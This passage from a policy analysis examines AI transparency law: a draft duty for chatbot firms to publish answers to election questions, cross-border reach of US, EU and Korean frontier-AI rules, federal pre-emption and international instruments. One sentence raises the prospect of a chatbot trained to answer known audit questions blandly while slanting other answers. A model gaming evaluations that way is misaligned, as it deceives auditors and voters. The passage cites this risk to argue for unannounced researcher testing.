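> This duty applies to any company whose chatbot had at least one million monthly users in the state during the previous calendar year. The company must ask each version it offers in the 120 days before a statewide election "Should I vote for ___?" 200 times for every candidate and measure on the statewide ballot. It must publish all the answers unedited within seven days of first offering that version. A change to the chatbot's standing instructions creates a new version. Each month in that period, the company must also publish how many conversations in the state named each candidate or measure, to the nearest thousand. Until two years after the election, it must let researchers at any accredited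 university question each version at its normal price and publish the results. The company must keep its test logs for five years and show them to the attorney general on request. A court may order it to pay up to $50,000 for each day that it withholds a required file or access, or leaves a knowingly false file online. No official may penalise a company for the content of an answer.

The ballot determines the questions, so no official chooses them. As in the earlier audit example, 200 answers are enough to reveal a large change in how often a chatbot favours a candidate. At 200 answers per name, a ballot with 30 names would require the company to collect 6,000 answers per version, which would cost $300 at five cents each.

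A company could train its chatbot to answer a known test question blandly and slant its other answers, so researchers need to be able to ask their own questions without warning.

| Part of the duty | In the draft | Where disputes would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A company whose chatbot has a million monthly users in the state | Counting people who use it without an account |
| Trigger | Offering a version in the 120 days before an election | Companies that run several variants at once |
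| Required act | Publish answers and counts, and give researchers access | Conversations that misspell a name or only hint at it |
| Recipient | The public, researchers and, for the logs, the attorney general | Few |
| Deadline | Seven days for answers, monthly for counts, two years for access | Few |
| Means of checking | Anyone can repeat the question, and the attorney general can inspect the logs | Only the company's records can confirm the counts |
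| Sanction | Up to $50,000 a day | For 120 days this comes to $6 million, or 0.03% of a $20 billion turnover |

The draft has all seven parts, though the penalty might not deter the largest companies.

The draft also has a reasonable chance under *Zauderer*. The company would disclose facts about its own product, unlike the pregnancy centres in *NIFLA*. What a chatbot answered is an uncontroversial fact, even though elections are controversial. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in 2019, when it upheld a notice for phone buyers about radiation guidelines and rejected the idea that a fact becomes controversial just because it relates to a disputed issue. The company wouldn't have to define bias or misinformation, which was the problem in *X Corp.*, and publishing raw answers resembles that court's suggestion about removed posts. The draft also wouldn't ban or label anyone's video,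 as AB 2839 did. xAI's trade-secret argument would be weak here too, since any user can already obtain the answers.

The draft's biggest legal risk is that it singles out elections. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), another federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that made news sites and other platforms publish details of the political advertisements they carried, partly because the law targeted political speech. A court might also treat a chatbot's answers as its developer's own speech, since the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts. Covering every subject would make the duty look less like a rule about elections, but someone would then have to choose the questions.

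The researcher access rule is the safest part constitutionally, because the company would only have to sell a service it already sells and wouldn't have to publish anything. A legislature could put the rule in a separate section so that it would survive if a court struck down the rest. Researchers could then still detect a slant, but they wouldn't know how many voters had asked about each candidate.

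## Applying the duties across borders

A state can easily enforce a publication order against a chatbot company that has an office and a bank account within its borders. Many AI developers have neither in most of the places where people use their models. Legislatures can reach them in four main ways: through the market, the place of development, the effects of a model, or a local representative.

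### Four ways to reach a company elsewhere

Conditioning market access on compliance is the most common way to apply duties to foreign companies, which comply because they want the customers. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a model that a business gives away for free can count. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app. It allowed them again about two months later, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy practices. The threat of losing a market has little effect on models that developers use only internally, because those models usually aren't on any market.

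A legislature can instead regulate developers based on where they work. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Officials can then apply the law to a model before its release, while the developer's staff and records are nearby. This approach works best for California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. It does little about a laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights, because anyone in California can then run a copy without buying it from an accountable seller.

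South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. This scope is broad, but a government may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no local assets. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines.

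The EU and South Korea also require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. In the EU, the representative of a model's provider keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the office why. The representative gives officials a local contact, but it can hand over only what the provider sends it. The test logs may be in another country whose law forbids their release. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

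### A US developer that releases a model worldwide

Suppose a San Francisco company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU's code of practice. It releases the model in all five places in the table. The dates show when each duty starts. METR summarises the American and European duties, and the Korean entries follow the AI Basic Act.

| | Framework | Release report | Incident report | Outside audit |
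|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, 1 January 2026 | Yes, 1 January 2026 | Yes, 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York | Yes, 1 January 2027 | Yes, 1 January 2027 | Yes, 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | Yes, 1 January 2028 | Yes, 1 January 2027 | Yes, 1 January 2027 | Yes, 1 January 2028 |
| EU | Yes, under the code, 2 August 2025 | Yes, to the AI Office, 2 August 2025 | Yes, 2 August 2025 | No, but outside evaluators normally test the model |
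| South Korea | Partly, 22 January 2026 | No | No separate duty | No |

If the company releases the model in December 2026, it owes a public report in California and a confidential one in the EU. If it waits until January 2027, it also owes reports in New York and Illinois.

The Illinois General Assembly's text leaves a gap in the first year because the release report must summarise risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. A developer that already has a framework for California can use that.

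New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that officials don't have to judge whether the model is safe.

South Korea requires companies to assess and reduce risks from systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, subject to some further criteria. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the science ministry. They don't have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

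### A Chinese developer that publishes weights

Now suppose a Chinese company with the same revenue trains a model of the same size, releases the weights publicly and has no office in any of the five places. None of the laws exempts it for being Chinese. If it hasn't signed the EU's code, it doesn't have to produce the framework and model report that the code requires, but it still has to assess risks and report serious incidents under the AI Act. Everywhere else, it would have to produce the same documents from the same dates, if the law there applies to it.

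| | Does the law reach it? | What could officials do? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unclear, because the act doesn't mention territory | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Probably, if a downloaded copy counts as the model "operating" there | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Probably, though the general duties have no territorial clause | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
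| EU | Yes, if the company put the model on the EU market | Fine it, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model |
| South Korea | Yes, if the model affects Korean users | Order it to comply, and fine it up to 30 million won |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The state definition of "deploy" supports this reading because it includes making a model available for copying. Cooley is more cautious about California, where courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. Crowell's reading seems right for a chatbot with paying Californian customers, but it is less certain for a model file that a Californian downloads from a Chinese server.

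The AI Act exempts providers of many free and open-source models from some paperwork and from appointing a representative, but not if the models pose systemic risk. South Korea requires a representative only above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country. A developer that releases its model's weights might not know how many people there use them, since people can run them without telling the developer.

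Even a successful order to withdraw the model would leave every downloaded copy working. Officials would probably turn to companies within their jurisdiction, such as the site that hosts the weights or a cloud provider that rents out the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the second company takes on the provider's duties.

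Something similar might happen in the United States by accident. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they have become frontier developers, because the state laws count the original training as well as the changes. An American bank that adapted the Chinese model could then owe a release report on it. The attorney general could find the bank, but the bank would know little about how the model was trained.

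All this assumes that the Chinese model is above the thresholds. Many capable models with downloadable weights were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the state laws wouldn't apply to them even if their developers were based in those states.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

The United States has a similar dispute over how rules apply across state borders. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power. A president can't do so by executive order alone.

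In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court unless Congress had clearly given the commission that power.

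The litigation has not settled much. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but the state replaced its law before the court ruled. A challenge to the frontier laws would probably rest on the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help protect its law, and notes that California's law lacks one.

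California has a good precedent, however. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A state can therefore set conditions for what companies sell there, even if they have to change what they do elsewhere. The ruling supports the release report, but it gives less support to a California demand for summaries of how a Texan developer uses an unreleased model in Texas.

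In Congress, support for pre-emption seems to have weakened during 2026, at least in the leading proposals. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (also covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also have overridden state laws. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, the three main proposals all left stronger state laws in place.

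None of them has passed, so the state laws stand.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

Opponents of separate state laws argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so 50 legislatures could each impose their own definitions, deadlines and audits on it. Engineers would spend time on paperwork that made nobody safer, and the strictest large state would in effect set the rules for people who can't vote there.

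That argument is fairly weak against the current frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the three states share one template, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Crowell & Moring report that on the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI published a single governance framework designed to fit all three states. Three nearly identical laws are a minor burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

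The argument would become stronger if California passed Assembly Bill 1, with its lower casualty threshold, and the others did not follow. It is also stronger for ordinary businesses, because an employer that buys a hiring tool has fewer lawyers than OpenAI and rules on hiring differ more between states.

Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to pass a law and hasn't. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience can give Congress evidence for writing a better one. It has already provided some, because the Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in California's definition of an incident before Congress could copy that definition into federal law.

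A federal minimum that lets states go further would keep this benefit but not give companies a single rule. If Congress wants one, that rule should be at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. A three-year ban on state laws, with a weak federal duty in their place, would mainly stop the reports that officials have just started to receive.

### US pressure on EU digital rules

The US government has also tried to weaken rules abroad. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations, including the EU's. That August he threatened to impose further tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them.

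US pressure became more specific after the European Commission fined X on 5 December 2025. Eleven days later the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had written to Elon Musk, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

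The American complaint has some basis. The EU's strictest duties fall mostly on American companies, and a company may find it easier to change a product worldwide than to run a separate European version. But the duties fall mostly on American companies largely because those companies have the most users. A visa ban is also a poor response to a fine that X is already challenging in court.

The effect of the pressure is hard to measure because nobody outside the Commission can count the cases it decided not to open. The pressure probably matters most where officials have discretion, such as when deciding whether to investigate or how much to fine. If a company misses a fixed deadline for a document, the two governments have less to bargain over. The banned campaigners were private citizens, so the bans could also discourage the outside researchers European regulators rely on for evidence.

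### What the shared instruments bind anyone to do

Governments have tried to agree on common practices instead. The table covers three of these instruments.

| | Who is bound | What they must do | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | No one, though companies can volunteer | Answer every question at least once a year | Removal from a web page |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Pass or keep measures against AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Discussion among the member states |
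| Paris Call | No one | Keep general promises on testing, shutdowns and sharing information | Nothing |

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima framework in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has run it since February 2025. The framework's first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how a company finds risks, secures its systems and labels AI content. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports and surveyed people who might use them.

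The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen described a whole company's practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Most companies didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and few gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many questions asked only whether a company did something. Some companies found the exercise useful for sorting out who was responsible for what, but fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report.

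Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework came out in May 2026. It asks developers and users of AI different questions and covers newer technology such as agents (OECD, 2026). These changes should make the answers easier to compare, but not easier to trust. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true.

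As of 19 November 2026, the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school had reported in both years. Mistral pledged in May to report but was not yet on the list. SoftBank's only report was from April 2025, although participants are supposed to report every 12 months.

None of the reports came from China. To take part, a company has to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the related Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so the Chinese developer in the example isn't eligible.

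The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to come into force. Each state decides whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies by other means. States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that aren't yet available. It would affect a developer only if the developer's own government passed a law because of it.

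President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models "transcend national borders". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

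Developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. The shutdown promise covers internal use, which the EU's market rules mostly do not cover. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and that is hard to dispute. It has no deadline or way to check compliance, and it asks developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reports, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

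The signatories' most useful promise may be to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they kept it, outsiders could compare models without waiting for every country to pass a law.

### Mutual recognition and a common report

Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts a check that another has already made. The EU and the United States do this with inspections of medicine factories, so that inspectors don't have to visit the same plant twice. They agreed to it in 1998, but the scheme didn't start working until 2017 because each side had to be satisfied that the other's inspections were good enough.

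The three American states offer a one-way version of this by letting developers follow a designated federal standard for incident reports. In New York, a developer that does so must still send the state a copy of any federal report. None of these provisions covers EU rules. States can't make treaties, but California's legislature could decide that a report to the AI Office satisfies California law.

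A common report format would be a more modest step. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* argues that standard disclosures let governments combine and compare what companies tell them. A developer could fill in one incident form with the date, model, harm, cause (if known) and steps taken, and send it to every regulator by the earliest of their deadlines. Each regulator could add a page for anything else its own law requires. This would save companies work, and EU officials could check whether California's regulators had received the same account.

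Both remedies depend on the duties being roughly alike. If California accepted a confidential EU model report in place of a public one, the public would lose access. Recognition can also weaken the stricter law, since a developer will choose the least demanding accepted regime. Illinois guards against this by requiring outside audits.

These arrangements also help mainly with companies that already intend to comply. A regulator using a shared form still can't force a developer without local assets to fill it in, retrieve logs that another government won't release, or recall weights that people have already downloaded. The regulator with the most power over the Chinese developer is in Beijing, and none of these arrangements obliges that regulator to share what it learns.
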